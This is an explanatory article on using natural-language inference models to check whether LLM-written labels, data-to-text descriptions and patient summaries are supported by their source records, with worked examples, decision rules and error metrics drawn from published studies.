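# Testing whether LLM-generated labels are supported by their source records with natural-language inference

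## What it means for a label to be supported, and how an entailment model tests it

Given a technician's note, a set of health readings or a group of documents, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, can assign a category, fill in a field, choose a name or write a one-line description. Each of these short texts is a label, and the LLM's input is the source record. LLMs sometimes put things into a label that the source record does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, and it can be used to check for hallucination with little computation. An NLI model takes the record and the label and returns a probability that the label follows from the record. Such models can be small. The one that Faujdar and Kadvani tested in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026)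 has about 184 million parameters and scored nearly four texts a second on a laptop.

### One repair, three labels

Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, had an LLM label 16,316 maintenance records from 280 wind turbines. The entire text of one record is "Replacement of the degraded pads of the main brake disc of the drive train." The field for the action taken was empty, and the LLM proposed "Replace brake pads", which the record supports. The LLM also proposed a candidate cause, "Normal service wear accelerated by repeated braking duty and temperature exposure". This is a sensible guess about brake pads, but nothing in the record concerns braking duty or temperature. A label such as "Brake pads inspected, no parts replaced" (an invented example, not from the study) would contradict the record.

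The unsupported cause results from how Malyi and colleagues built the cause fields. They used batches of similar records, and they accept that a single record need not document every cause attached to it. The cause is harmless as background for an engineer, but it would mislead as evidence about this particular turbine.

A label is faithful, or supported, when it is stated in the record or follows from it. This is different from being true. Repeated braking may well have worn these pads, but the record doesn't support that cause, so the label would be unfaithful even if true. If the technician wrote "brake" after working on another part, "Replace brake pads" would be faithful but false. An NLI test can establish only faithfulness, however good the model, because it compares two texts and has no access to the turbine.

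The distinction comes from research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a news article about the London mayoral contest that never mentions the year. One system's summary added "2016", which was correct. They argue that such additions are acceptable when they are true, though they concede that researchers disagree. Allowing additions looks risky, judging by their own results. Annotators judged summaries of 500 articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of the machine-written ones, and over 90% of the material that the systems had added from outside the article was wrong. Today's LLMs know far more than those older systems, but labels should be held to the stricter standard whatever the error rate. Anyone who counts failure causes across an archive wants to count what technicians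 recorded, and a guess distorts that count even when it is true.

An unsupported label either contradicts its source or adds something the source doesn't contain. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) illustrates both with a sentence giving the total charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. Changing the total to 899.50 contradicts the source. Keeping the total and adding that it is roughly the price of a new iPhone 14 doesn't contradict the source, but a reader couldn't confirm the addition from the booking. The literature calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but "contradicted" and "absent" are safer terms because papers define "intrinsic" differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for direct conflict with the source. Maynez and colleagues use it for any misuse of material from the source,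 including a summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, which the article neither confirmed nor contradicted.

A test for support has to fail absent labels, which the text neither supports nor contradicts, as well as contradicted ones. Malyi and colleagues used two different standards when they checked 800 of their labelled records by hand. They required positive support for any maintenance type that the LLM had changed, but they approved an unchanged type unless the text clearly contradicted it. They approved 64.9% of the changed types and 99.2% of the unchanged ones. Part of that gap exists because changed labels are the harder cases, but part comes from the lenient standard, under which nearly any label passes if the record has almost no text.

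### The standard of an ordinary reader

In NLI, the premise is the text taken as given, here the source record, and the hypothesis is the text under test, here the label. The premise may *entail* the hypothesis, *contradict* it, or be *neutral* towards it. A neutral premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. An NLI model should classify "Replace brake pads" as entailed, the invented inspection label as contradicted, and the cause as neutral. Entailment depends on direction. "The crew replaced the brake pads" entails "The crew did some work on the brake", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

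Entailment here is looser than logical proof. Under the standard definition, repeated in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a premise entails a hypothesis if people who read the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) show in *Defining Textual Entailment* why strict logic is unsuitable. In logic a self-contradictory text implies everything, so a record that contradicted itself would support any label. Logic also excludes some inferences that people ordinarily make. People infer from "Most of the passengers survived" that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. They also infer from a mention of Algerians in Paris that there are Algerians in France, which requires knowing that Paris is in France.

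The standard definition also allows inferences that the text does not entail. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer that they are reading something, but the sentence does not entail that. Korman and colleagues therefore define entailment as what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring from the content of the text. They also note that this kind of entailment is nonmonotonic, meaning that more text can undo it. If the brake record also said "Pads out of stock, job postponed", it would no longer follow that anyone replaced anything. A test that uses only part of a record can therefore give the wrong result.

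The word "typical" is hard to apply to specialist records, because a turbine engineer infers things from a maintenance note that most people would not. Malyi and colleagues let their assessor use this kind of knowledge when judging failure modes, but he still limited what a record could support. One record described an alarm on a generator bearing and an improvement after the crew replaced parts. He judged that this supported "bearing defect" but not the more exact diagnosis of rolling-contact fatigue. NLI models learned from people without an engineer's training, so they may not agree with the assessor about which labels a record supports.

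### From sentence pairs to three probabilities

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the Stanford corpus, which set the pattern for NLI training data. About 2,500 online workers saw captions of photographs without the photographs. For each caption, they wrote a new one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs.

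"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same boat. The workers can assume they do because both sentences refer to the scene in one photograph. The same assumption works for labels because a label describes its own record, but it is less safe when one record covers several jobs.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs built by much the same method. Its premises come from ten kinds of English, including fiction, travel guides, government reports and telephone calls. People do not fully agree on the answers in either corpus. When five people labelled the same MultiNLI pair, they were unanimous 58.2% of the time, and individual judgements matched the majority 88.7% of the time. In the Stanford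 corpus, agreement was weakest on the neutral class, which is unfortunate because plausible additions like the brake-wear cause belong in that class.

Operational records differ from these premises. *The record is part of the task* (2026) describes maintenance work orders as telegraphic and written under time pressure. The main obstacle may be grammar, since a parser recognised 91% of MultiNLI premises as complete sentences, whereas the brake record has no main verb. Length is not the main obstacle, because MultiNLI premises are also short, averaging 22 words.

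An NLI model learns from such pairs to produce three numbers, one per class. The published code for Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, a widely available model of this type, shows the steps. The program joins premise and hypothesis into one input, and the network returns a raw score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(entailment) = exp(e) / [exp(e) + exp(n) + exp(c)]

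where e, n and c are the raw scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction. With scores of 2, 1 and −1 the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. They always sum to one, so a class can gain only at the expense of the others. This model picks the right class for 90% of MultiNLI test pairs. That figure describes performance on sentences like its training data and promises little about work orders.

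### Running the test

The first step is to write the record as text. A free-text note needs no change, but a table row or structured file has to be converted, usually with a template that turns each field into a sentence. Jing and colleagues tried an NLI-based model on hotel and holiday-home data in JSON, a format of nested field names and values, and got promising accuracy only after rewriting the data as plain text.

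The next step is to turn the label into a full sentence, because a category name alone is not a claim. Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) call this verbalisation in *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference*. To decide whether "We need to raise tariffs" concerns the economy or welfare, they form the hypotheses "This text is about economy" and "This text is about welfare" and run the model once on each. They advise using everyday language and warn against academic definitions. The label "Replace brake pads" might become "The record describes replacing the brake pads".

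The model then returns its three probabilities, and a decision rule turns them into a verdict. Laurer and colleagues choose the category whose hypothesis has the highest entailment probability. This works for classification but doesn't test support, because one category is always chosen even if the record supports none of them. A test of support has to judge each label on its own, and two rules for this are common.

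One rule accepts the label if entailment is the most probable of the three classes. Another accepts it if the entailment probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the model assigns 0.45 to entailment, 0.40 to neutral and 0.15 to contradiction. The label passes the first rule, even though the other two classes have a combined probability of 0.55, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. The first rule behaves like a threshold that varies between one third and one half, depending on how the remaining probability divides between neutral and contradiction. A fixed threshold above one half is therefore always stricter, while a low one, such as 0.3, can accept a label even when neutral is more probable. A fixed threshold has the practical advantage that users can adjust it, preferably based on labels that people have checked.

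Both rules treat neutral and contradicted labels alike. *Enoki* (2026), a hallucination detector, adds the two probabilities together, and Faujdar and Kadvani's score, one minus the entailment probability, is the same quantity. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps them apart by subtracting the contradiction probability from the entailment probability. A supported claim then scores near one, a contradicted claim near minus one, and a claim the source neither supports nor contradicts near zero. This distinction helps a person repairing the label decide whether to correct a contradicted value or delete an absent one. However, flagging only negative scores is a mistake, because it approves any label the record doesn't contradict.

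### The wording of the hypothesis

Small changes in wording change what the test checks. "This record is about brake pads" checks only the topic, so it would pass even if the label were the false "Brake pads inspected, no parts replaced". "The crew replaced the brake pads" checks the action, but also requires that the crew finished the job. Malyi and colleagues accepted action labels that rested on a plan or a recommendation, so a test meant to match their judgement should not require completed work.

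Whether a label passes can depend on how much of its definition the tested sentence includes, as another record in their archive shows. A contractor inspected the pipes between a cooler and a gearbox, found corrosion and removed it. The LLM labelled the job "Inspection". The label passes if the sentence is "The contractor carried out an inspection", because the record entails it. But the labelling instructions reserved "Inspection" for checks without immediate repair. The label fails if the sentence includes that condition, because the record contradicts "The contractor inspected the pipes and repaired nothing".

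Experiments do not support putting a label's full definition in the hypothesis. *EpiLens* (2026), a study of tools for labelling epidemiology papers, used the hypothesis "This paper is about" followed by the label. Substituting one-sentence definitions from its coding rules lowered the scores on most tasks. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) had already found that dictionary definitions alone usually worked badly. Because a short hypothesis may test too little and a precise one may be too hard for the model, it is reasonable to split the definition into several plain sentences and test each one.

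Rewording a hypothesis can also change the verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. *Political DEBATE* (2024) trained its models on reworded hypotheses to bring them closer to the ideal of treating "This document is about Trump" and "This text discusses Trump" alike. In *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning* (2024), a study of hateful and offensive posts, changing the verb in the hypothesis moved the average F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false detections, by about 20 points in either direction. A simple check, from *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024), is to reword each hypothesis several ways without changing its meaning and count how often at least one rewording flips the verdict. Labels whose verdicts flip are worth checking by hand.

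### Counting errors

The test can fail in two ways. A false entailment is a verdict of "entailed" on a label that the record does not support. A false alarm is a verdict of "not entailed" on a label that the record does support. Suppose an LLM produces 1,000 labels, of which 100 are unsupported, and the test gives these results:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported labels | 80 | 20 (false entailments) | 100 |
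| Supported labels | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of unsupported labels that the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of supported labels that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are unsupported, here 80 of 170, or 47%, so a reviewer who checks the flagged labels will find that more than half are supported.

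Plain accuracy is 89%, but this figure is nearly useless here because accepting every label would give 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported labels accepted (90%) and the share of unsupported labels flagged (80%), which is 85%. Accepting every label would give a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Laurer and colleagues prefer this measure because many of their datasets also have classes of very unequal size.

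Precision depends heavily on how common unsupported labels are. Faujdar and Kadvani report 86.5% precision and 62.5% recall for their NLI detector on a question-answering benchmark where about half of the answers are hallucinated by design. Together, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 10%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same in an archive where one label in ten is unsupported, precision would fall to about 42%.

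### The first trial on summaries

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, applied this idea to machine-written text. They reasoned that a news article should entail everything in its summary, so they counted neutral content as an error. To score a summary, they compared each of its sentences with every sentence of the article, kept the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, and averaged these probabilities. They used the scores to choose among alternative summaries of the same article.

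The results were poor. In a sample of 107 articles for which both correct and incorrect summaries were available, the summarising system's first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time. Choosing by entailment score cut this to 28.0% with BERT, the best of five NLI models, but raised it to 51.4% with the worst. On new articles, for which only a weaker model was available, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. In a simpler test, each model was given a source sentence and had to choose between a correct and an incorrect summary sentence. The best model chose the incorrect one 32.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for people.

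In one failure, the source reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection the day after his death. All five models gave an entailment score of at least 96% to a sentence claiming that the house "was built for inspection". Falke and colleagues attributed the failure to differences between the training sentences and news prose, and to the models' tendency to score a sentence higher when it shares words with the source.

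They concluded that standard NLI training data transferred poorly to the task. Barrantes, Herudek and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, repeated the ranking experiment with models trained on Adversarial NLI, a newer and harder collection of pairs, and got significantly better results. The model used in both *EpiLens* and Faujdar and Kadvani's laptop study was also trained on Adversarial NLI, along with MultiNLI and FEVER, a dataset for checking factual claims against evidence.

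## Checking sentences generated from restaurant and encyclopedia records

Database records suit an entailment model better than the news articles that Falke and colleagues used, because a record is short and its facts are explicit. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) built a test for programs that turn such records into prose, a task called data-to-text generation. The programs came from two research competitions that predate today's LLMs. In E2E they described restaurants, and in WebNLG they described people, places and other subjects from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. These descriptions are longer than most labels, but the same test works for a two-word category.

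### From triples to sentences

The test takes facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "Blue Spice | area | riverside", where Blue Spice is a restaurant. Dušek and Kasner turn each triple into a sentence using a template with gaps for the subject and object. For E2E they wrote eight templates by hand. One of them, "SUBJECT is located in the OBJECT", gives "Blue Spice is located in the riverside". A yes-or-no field needs a different sentence for each value, such as "The Cricketers is family-friendly" and "The Punter is not family-friendly".

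WebNLG has too many predicates for this. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, counted 411 in a later version, compared with seven in E2E. Dušek and Kasner therefore took human-written sentences that expressed a single triple and replaced the names with gaps. If a predicate had several such sentences, they picked one at random. If it had none, they used the template "The PREDICATE of SUBJECT is OBJECT", which fits any triple but often produces bad English. For one E2E restaurant, it would give "The family friendly of The Punter is no".

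An LLM can now write the templates. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), a study of question answering over tables, gives an LLM the column names and some sample values and asks for five sentences that use every column exactly once. A person can check these templates once and reuse them for every row.

Having an LLM rewrite each record separately is riskier. In *OMNIA* (2026), a study of adding missing facts to knowledge graphs, an LLM with a simple prompt changed the meaning of 38 of 500 triples when it turned them into sentences. Telling the LLM to keep each triple as it was, even if false, eliminated these errors. If an LLM corrects a record while rewriting it, the NLI model's premise no longer matches the record.

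### One check in each direction

Dušek and Kasner used a RoBERTa language model already trained for NLI on MultiNLI and did not train it further. A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three classes.

Their worked example is a record with two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." To find hallucinations, they join the record's sentences into one premise and use the generated text as the hypothesis. To find omissions, they swap the roles, so that the generated text is the premise and each fact in turn is the hypothesis. The model gave these probabilities:

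| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | Generated text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Hallucination |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Passed |

The text therefore has both faults, because it adds the children and leaves out the pub. Dušek and Kasner also compute a confidence score, the lowest entailment probability in the set, which is 0.04 here.

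The verdicts are right, but the model classed both failed pairs as contradictions when they are neutral. The record doesn't mention children, and a place that admits children can still be a pub. The error matters only if the score distinguishes the two classes. For example, subtracting contradiction from entailment gives −0.61 for the generated text, which would wrongly suggest that the record rules out children.

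The omission check runs once per fact, so it identifies which facts are missing. The hallucination check runs once on the whole text, so it can show that part of the text is unsupported but not which part. This is inconvenient for a paragraph but hardly matters for a short label.

The omission check doesn't suit labels meant to include only some of a record's facts. "Riverside pub" would be a good label for a restaurant with seven recorded facts, but it would fail the check because it leaves out the price, the rating and the other facts. For programs that choose which facts to mention, Dušek and Kasner recommend running only the hallucination check, unless the chosen facts are known in advance. In that case, both checks can use those facts alone. If the labelling instructions require a type and an area, for example, it makes sense to test whether the label gives those two facts and ignore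 the rest.

When an LLM instead extracts facts from free text, the text is the source record. Using the text as the premise and an extracted fact as the hypothesis therefore tests for hallucination, which is easy to confuse with the omission check because the computation is the same. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) used NLI to check extracted triples, with a set of rules to turn each one into a hypothesis. Triples that people considered factual tended to get high entailment probabilities. Where people and the LLM disagreed about a triple, the NLI scores did not consistently match either judgement, so they were more useful for choosing cases to inspect than for deciding which judgement was correct.

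### Agreement with crowd ratings and with a rule script

For WebNLG, Dušek and Kasner tested 2,230 texts written by ten programs from 223 records. Crowd workers had rated on a scale from 1 to 3 how correctly each text represented its record, and Dušek and Kasner counted a text as correct if its average rating was at least 2.5. The NLI verdicts agreed with these labels for 77.5% of the texts. NLI flagged 77.2% of the flawed texts, and 79.6% of the texts it flagged were flawed. These figures imply that about 53% of the texts counted as flawed and that NLI wrongly flagged about 22% of the correct ones.

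For E2E they had 13,230 texts by 21 programs, but the competition's crowd ratings were unreliable, so they compared the NLI verdicts with a rule-based script's. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) describe the script in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*. It searches a text for wordings that express each field's values, using patterns they tuned on 500 examples, and compares what it finds with the record. The NLI verdicts agreed with the script on 93.3% of the texts, with a detection rate of 89.5% and precision of 91.0%.

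The E2E results were compared with a program that applies the same patterns every time, while the WebNLG results were compared with averaged opinions and a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. The gap between 77.5% and 93.3% therefore does not measure how much harder encyclopedia facts are, although E2E texts do have a narrower vocabulary. The size of the record made almost no difference on either dataset, but these records are small, with at most seven triples in a WebNLG input.

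Templates mattered much more on E2E than on WebNLG. When Dušek and Kasner used only the fallback template, agreement on E2E fell from 93.3% to 87.4%. The detection rate rose slightly, to 91.3%, but the reported figures imply that the false-alarm rate went from about 5% to about 15%. On WebNLG, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 76.8%. This small drop does not show that templates are unimportant for varied data, because the WebNLG templates were picked at random from extracted sentences and many were little better than the fallback. Dušek and Kasner call this a weak point of their method.

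### Comparison on texts that experts checked

Rule scripts make mistakes too, so Dušek and Kasner also compared several checkers on E2E texts that experts had labelled. One set contained 400 outputs from versions of a program called TGen, and 38 of these outputs were flawed. The other contained 200 descriptions by crowd workers, who often omit facts or add their own, and 80 of these were flawed. The following counts are calculated from the published rates. Slug2Slug, another rule-based checker, matches keywords and looks only for omissions.

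| Checker | TGen: flawed texts found (of 38) | TGen: false alarms (of 362) | Human: flawed texts found (of 80) | Human: false alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, handwritten templates | 36 | 7 | 50 | 30 |
| NLI, fallback template | 37 | 66 | 54 | 46 |
| E2E rule script | 38 | 2 | 80 | 23 |
| Slug2Slug | 38 | 0 | 44 | 11 |

On the TGen outputs, NLI with a handful of handwritten templates was 97.8% accurate, close to the rule script's 99.5%. With the fallback template, it was 83.3% accurate, worse than the 90.5% from accepting every text.

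On the human-written texts, accuracy fell to 70.0%, compared with 88.5% for the script and 60% for accepting everything. Much of the loss came from one value, the fact that a place is a restaurant, which Dušek and Kasner describe as noisy. When they ignored it, the detection rate rose from 62.5% to 97.6% and accuracy rose to 76.5%. This is probably because the model treated a place serving Indian food as a restaurant, as most readers would, whereas the experts counted the missing word as an omission. These misses would not matter for a label that is meant to include only some of the facts in a record.

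The remaining errors were almost all false alarms, and they are more worrying. People and LLMs phrase things in more ways than TGen did, so testing LLM-written labels will probably produce more false alarms than the 7 in 362 on TGen's outputs.

The rule script's advantage depends on a lot of work for one small domain. Its patterns would be useless for wind turbines, while the NLI model would need only new templates. A small neural classifier did poorly despite being trained on E2E texts, wrongly flagging 289 of the 362 correct TGen outputs.

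### Why the verdicts differed

Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset. In 40 of the E2E cases, the problem was how to interpret a value. A text might call a restaurant "cheap" when the record gives its price range as "less than £20", or "adult only" when the record says that it is not family-friendly. The script accepts both because they are conventions of the dataset, while the NLI model flags them. Most readers would infer that a restaurant in that price range is cheap. "Adult only" claims more than the record supports, because a place can be unsuitable for families without turning children away, so the model's verdict seems better by the standard of justified inference. Where a convention is legitimate, a simple remedy, which Dušek and Kasner did not test, would be to include it in the template, for example "The Punter costs less than £20, which is cheap".

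Poor templates contributed to 22 of the WebNLG disagreements. The template for nationality, "SUBJECT was OBJECT", works with "French" but fails when the database has "United States" or "French people". For the novel *Aenir*, the template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language". The model then flagged "aenir is written in english" as a hallucination, since for most subjects, having a language doesn't mean being written in it. In another seven cases, the format of a value caused the disagreement. For example, the model reported an omission when the database had "Asterix (comicsCharacter)" and the text had only "asterix".

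The crowd workers tended to mark down clumsy or badly organised texts even when every fact was right, which explains 14 of the WebNLG disagreements. The NLI model usually accepted such texts, which is the right result for a test of support.

The rule script missed wording that nobody had written a pattern for. It reported that one description of The Cricketers omitted that the place was family-friendly, although the text described food "for all the family". It also missed additions that match no field. When one text called a restaurant named Giraffe "beautiful" and "reasonably liked", the NLI model flagged a hallucination but the script did not. This is the strongest argument for using NLI on labels, because an LLM can add a flattering adjective or a plausible cause that no list of patterns covers.

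Dušek and Kasner judged the NLI verdict right and the crowd rating wrong in 42 of the 100 WebNLG disagreements. They judged the crowd right in 51, and the other 7 were unclear or wrong on both sides. For E2E, they judged the NLI verdict right in 45 cases and the script right in 34, and another 18 were unclear or wrong on both sides. (The E2E counts add up to 97.) They conclude that the true accuracy is probably higher than the reported figures.

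That conclusion is reasonable, but the counts support only a rough estimate. If the WebNLG sample is typical, the model was wrong in 51% to 58% of the disagreements, and its true accuracy would be about 87% to 89%. The accuracy estimate assumes that the model and the crowd were right whenever they agreed, which cannot be checked with this sample because it contains only disagreements. Dušek and Kasner were also judging their own method.

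The 45 E2E cases also do not show that the model is better than the script. On the TGen outputs that experts had labelled, the script made two errors and the model nine. Dušek and colleagues expected their patterns to work well on such outputs because neural programs tend to use common phrasings. The outputs of 21 different programs probably contained more wordings that the patterns missed.

### Current generators and later versions of the check

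The systems that generate text have changed more than the test has. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had experts check outputs for 100 WebNLG records. The experts found unsupported facts in 40% of the texts from BART, an older neural model trained for the task, and in 5% of those from Llama 3.3, a prompted LLM. Omissions fell from 25% to 6%. The experts found no hallucinations in the output of a third system, a rule-based program written by LLMs. When labels follow a fixed format, having an LLM write such a program once may be safer than having it write every label and then testing the labels.

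The remaining errors are mostly unsupported additions. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) manually compared two systems' texts for 110 WebNLG records. T5, an older model with task-specific training, produced corrupted names, wrong relations and some unsupported additions, and it omitted facts in 11 texts. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a current LLM, omitted one fact and contradicted none, but nine of its texts added plausible claims that the record did not support. For current LLMs, the hallucination check therefore matters far more than the omission check, and it has to catch plausible additions.

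Researchers now often use another LLM for this check. Lango and Dušek used Llama 3.3 to check whether a text adds unsupported facts or omits any triples, as Dušek and Kasner had done with an NLI model. Priyanka and colleagues used two LLM judges, which found most of T5's corrupted names and wrong relations but flagged only one of the twelve plausible additions in the two systems' texts. Onderková and Dušek similarly warn in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that trained metrics and LLM judges have limited reliability, especially for inferences.

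The choice of judge can also change a study's conclusion. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine LLMs were less faithful to altered records than to true ones. Llama 4 Scout, for example, received a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote 1620, which is true but unfaithful to the record. Such cases were rare. Based on scores from Kimi K3, the judge that agreed better with people, altered data lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores would have suggested a much stronger effect, a drop of 0.18 points.

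It is hard to tell whether these judges improve on the 2020 method. Dušek and Kasner's confidence score had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the WebNLG crowd ratings. Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, tried 29 other measures on 100 texts from the same ratings, and the best, the combined score of three LLMs, reached 0.64. The samples and the type of correlation differ, so the comparison is rough, and noise in the ratings may limit every method. The form of the record also mattered here. Removing the special characters from the triples to make them look more like text improved most of the other measures but cut the LLMs' correlation to 0.37.

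Efimov-Zhang and colleagues reran the NLI check and compared it with newer methods, namely a prompted GPT-5.1 and smaller LLMs that they had trained to list the errors in a text. On one set of WebNLG texts, the correlation with human judgements of how much of the text was supported was 0.73 for NLI, 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 0.89 for the best trained model. On another WebNLG set, the scores for individual texts were almost the same, at 0.62, 0.62 and 0.64. On E2E, the NLI check matched the best trained model at recognising correct texts and was slightly better at finding omissions. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the handwritten templates, which suit a domain with so few predicates.

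Additions were again hard to detect. The NLI check found 33% of the E2E texts that annotators had marked as containing added information, and 31% of the texts it flagged for additions had been marked that way. This was better overall than any of the trained models, but the annotators barely agreed on which texts contained additions, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the check works. Neither this test nor the one by Priyanka and colleagues shows how well an NLI model detects plausible additions by a current LLM.

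Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also used the NLI verdicts to correct triples that a program had extracted from text. Extracting triples is similar to filling in the fields of a record. They gave an LLM the verdicts as feedback for three rounds of correction. On the GenWiki dataset, the F1 score for exactly correct triples rose from 40.9 to 49.4 when Gemma 3 12B made the corrections but fell to 40.1 with Qwen3 14B. On WebNLG, Gemma raised the score by just over one point, while Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 8B lowered it. A false alarm that would take a human reviewer a few seconds to dismiss can lead an LLM to change a correct value, so automatic repair needs a more precise test than manual review does.

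## Checking patient summaries written from health-monitoring records

A summary for a patient has to explain its record, not just repeat it as a restaurant description can, and explanations usually add information that isn't in the record. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) tested LLM-written summaries of menstrual-health data, the kind that apps and wearable devices collect. They measured faithfulness by a violation rate, the share of a summary's claims that the record doesn't entail.

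### The records and the prompts

The 500 records, each covering one day, are semi-synthetic: a program generated them from published findings about menstrual cycles. The program draws a cycle length and a day, works out the phase, and then draws sleep, resting heart rate, other signals and symptoms, most of which depend on values already set. Poor sleep, for example, adds four to eight beats a minute to the resting heart rate. The program then hides some fields to imitate different kinds of user, leaving two or three for someone who tracks very little and nine to twelve for someone with an advanced wearable device. A confidence score falls as more fields go missing.

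Three LLMs each summarised every record under three prompts, producing 4,500 summaries. The models, all old by current standards, were GPT-4o (the largest), Qwen2.5-14B (mid-sized) and Phi-4-mini (small). Under the basic prompt, they had to write a friendly summary in simple language. A stricter prompt added rules, such as claiming only what the record supports, hedging when evidence is incomplete and not suggesting a diagnosis. The third prompt kept these rules and added up to three plain-language definitions retrieved from a collection of medical terms.

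### From a record to a violation rate

Ayadi and colleagues build the premise by joining statements that each give a field and its value, covering every non-empty field of the record except its identifier. This is closer to Dušek and Kasner's fallback template than to their handwritten ones. Each hypothesis is an atomic claim, a small statement from the summary that a reader can check separately.

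The entailment model is Hugging Face's *PubMedBERT-MNLI-MedNLI*, which its developers trained first on MultiNLI and then on MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on patients' medical histories. It classified 86.7% of its evaluation pairs correctly. A claim counts as supported only if entailment is the most probable class.

The usage example on the model's page passes two sentences as separate texts, so the program returns two sets of probabilities and never compares the sentences. Anyone reusing the model has to pass the record and the claim together as a pair. In the page's training log, the evaluation loss, which penalises confident mistakes, more than doubled while accuracy rose by only about two points. The model's probabilities are therefore probably overconfident, which would matter more for a fixed threshold than for the rule Ayadi and colleagues used.

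For a summary with n claims, the violation rate is

M = (1/n) × Σ (1 − sᵢ)

where sᵢ is 1 if the record entails claim i and 0 otherwise. Suppose a record gives the phase as luteal (the part of the cycle after ovulation), sleep quality as poor and the trend in heart-rate variability as decreasing. An invented summary of it might give these claims:

| Claim | Entailed by the record? |
|---|---|
| You are in the luteal phase. | Yes |
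| You slept poorly. | Yes |
| Your heart-rate variability has been falling. | Yes |
| Heart-rate variability is the variation in time between heartbeats. | No |
| Stress is lowering your heart-rate variability. | No |

The record does not entail two of the five claims, so the violation rate is 2/5, or 0.40. A harmless definition and an invented cause count equally toward this rate.

### What the rates show

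Ayadi and colleagues averaged the rates over the 500 summaries for each combination of model and prompt:

| Model | Basic prompt | Rules | Rules and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.264 | 0.186 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.190 | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| All three | 0.242 | 0.188 | 0.178 |

Most of the improvement came from the rules. The definitions helped only GPT-4o, and the other two models' rates did not change significantly. Averaged over the prompts, Qwen had the lowest rate (0.172), followed by GPT-4o (0.201) and Phi-4-mini (0.235). Qwen did best with the basic prompt and with the rules, but GPT-4o did slightly better than Qwen once it had definitions.

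A lower rate does not necessarily mean fewer unsupported claims. The average summary grew from about five sentences under the basic prompt to about nine when the prompt included rules and definitions. If the number of claims per sentence stayed the same, the number of unsupported claims per summary rose by roughly 30%, even though their share fell. A patient who reads the whole summary sees all of them, so a study that compares texts of different lengths should report the count as well as the rate.

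### Text missing from the premise

The rates in the last column are corrected figures. Ayadi and colleagues first tested every claim against the record alone, although the third prompt also gave the LLM definitions and told it to use them in its explanations. When a summary explained heart-rate variability in the words of a retrieved definition, the test flagged the explanation as unsupported. This was an error in the test, because the premise should have included the definitions the LLM was told to use.

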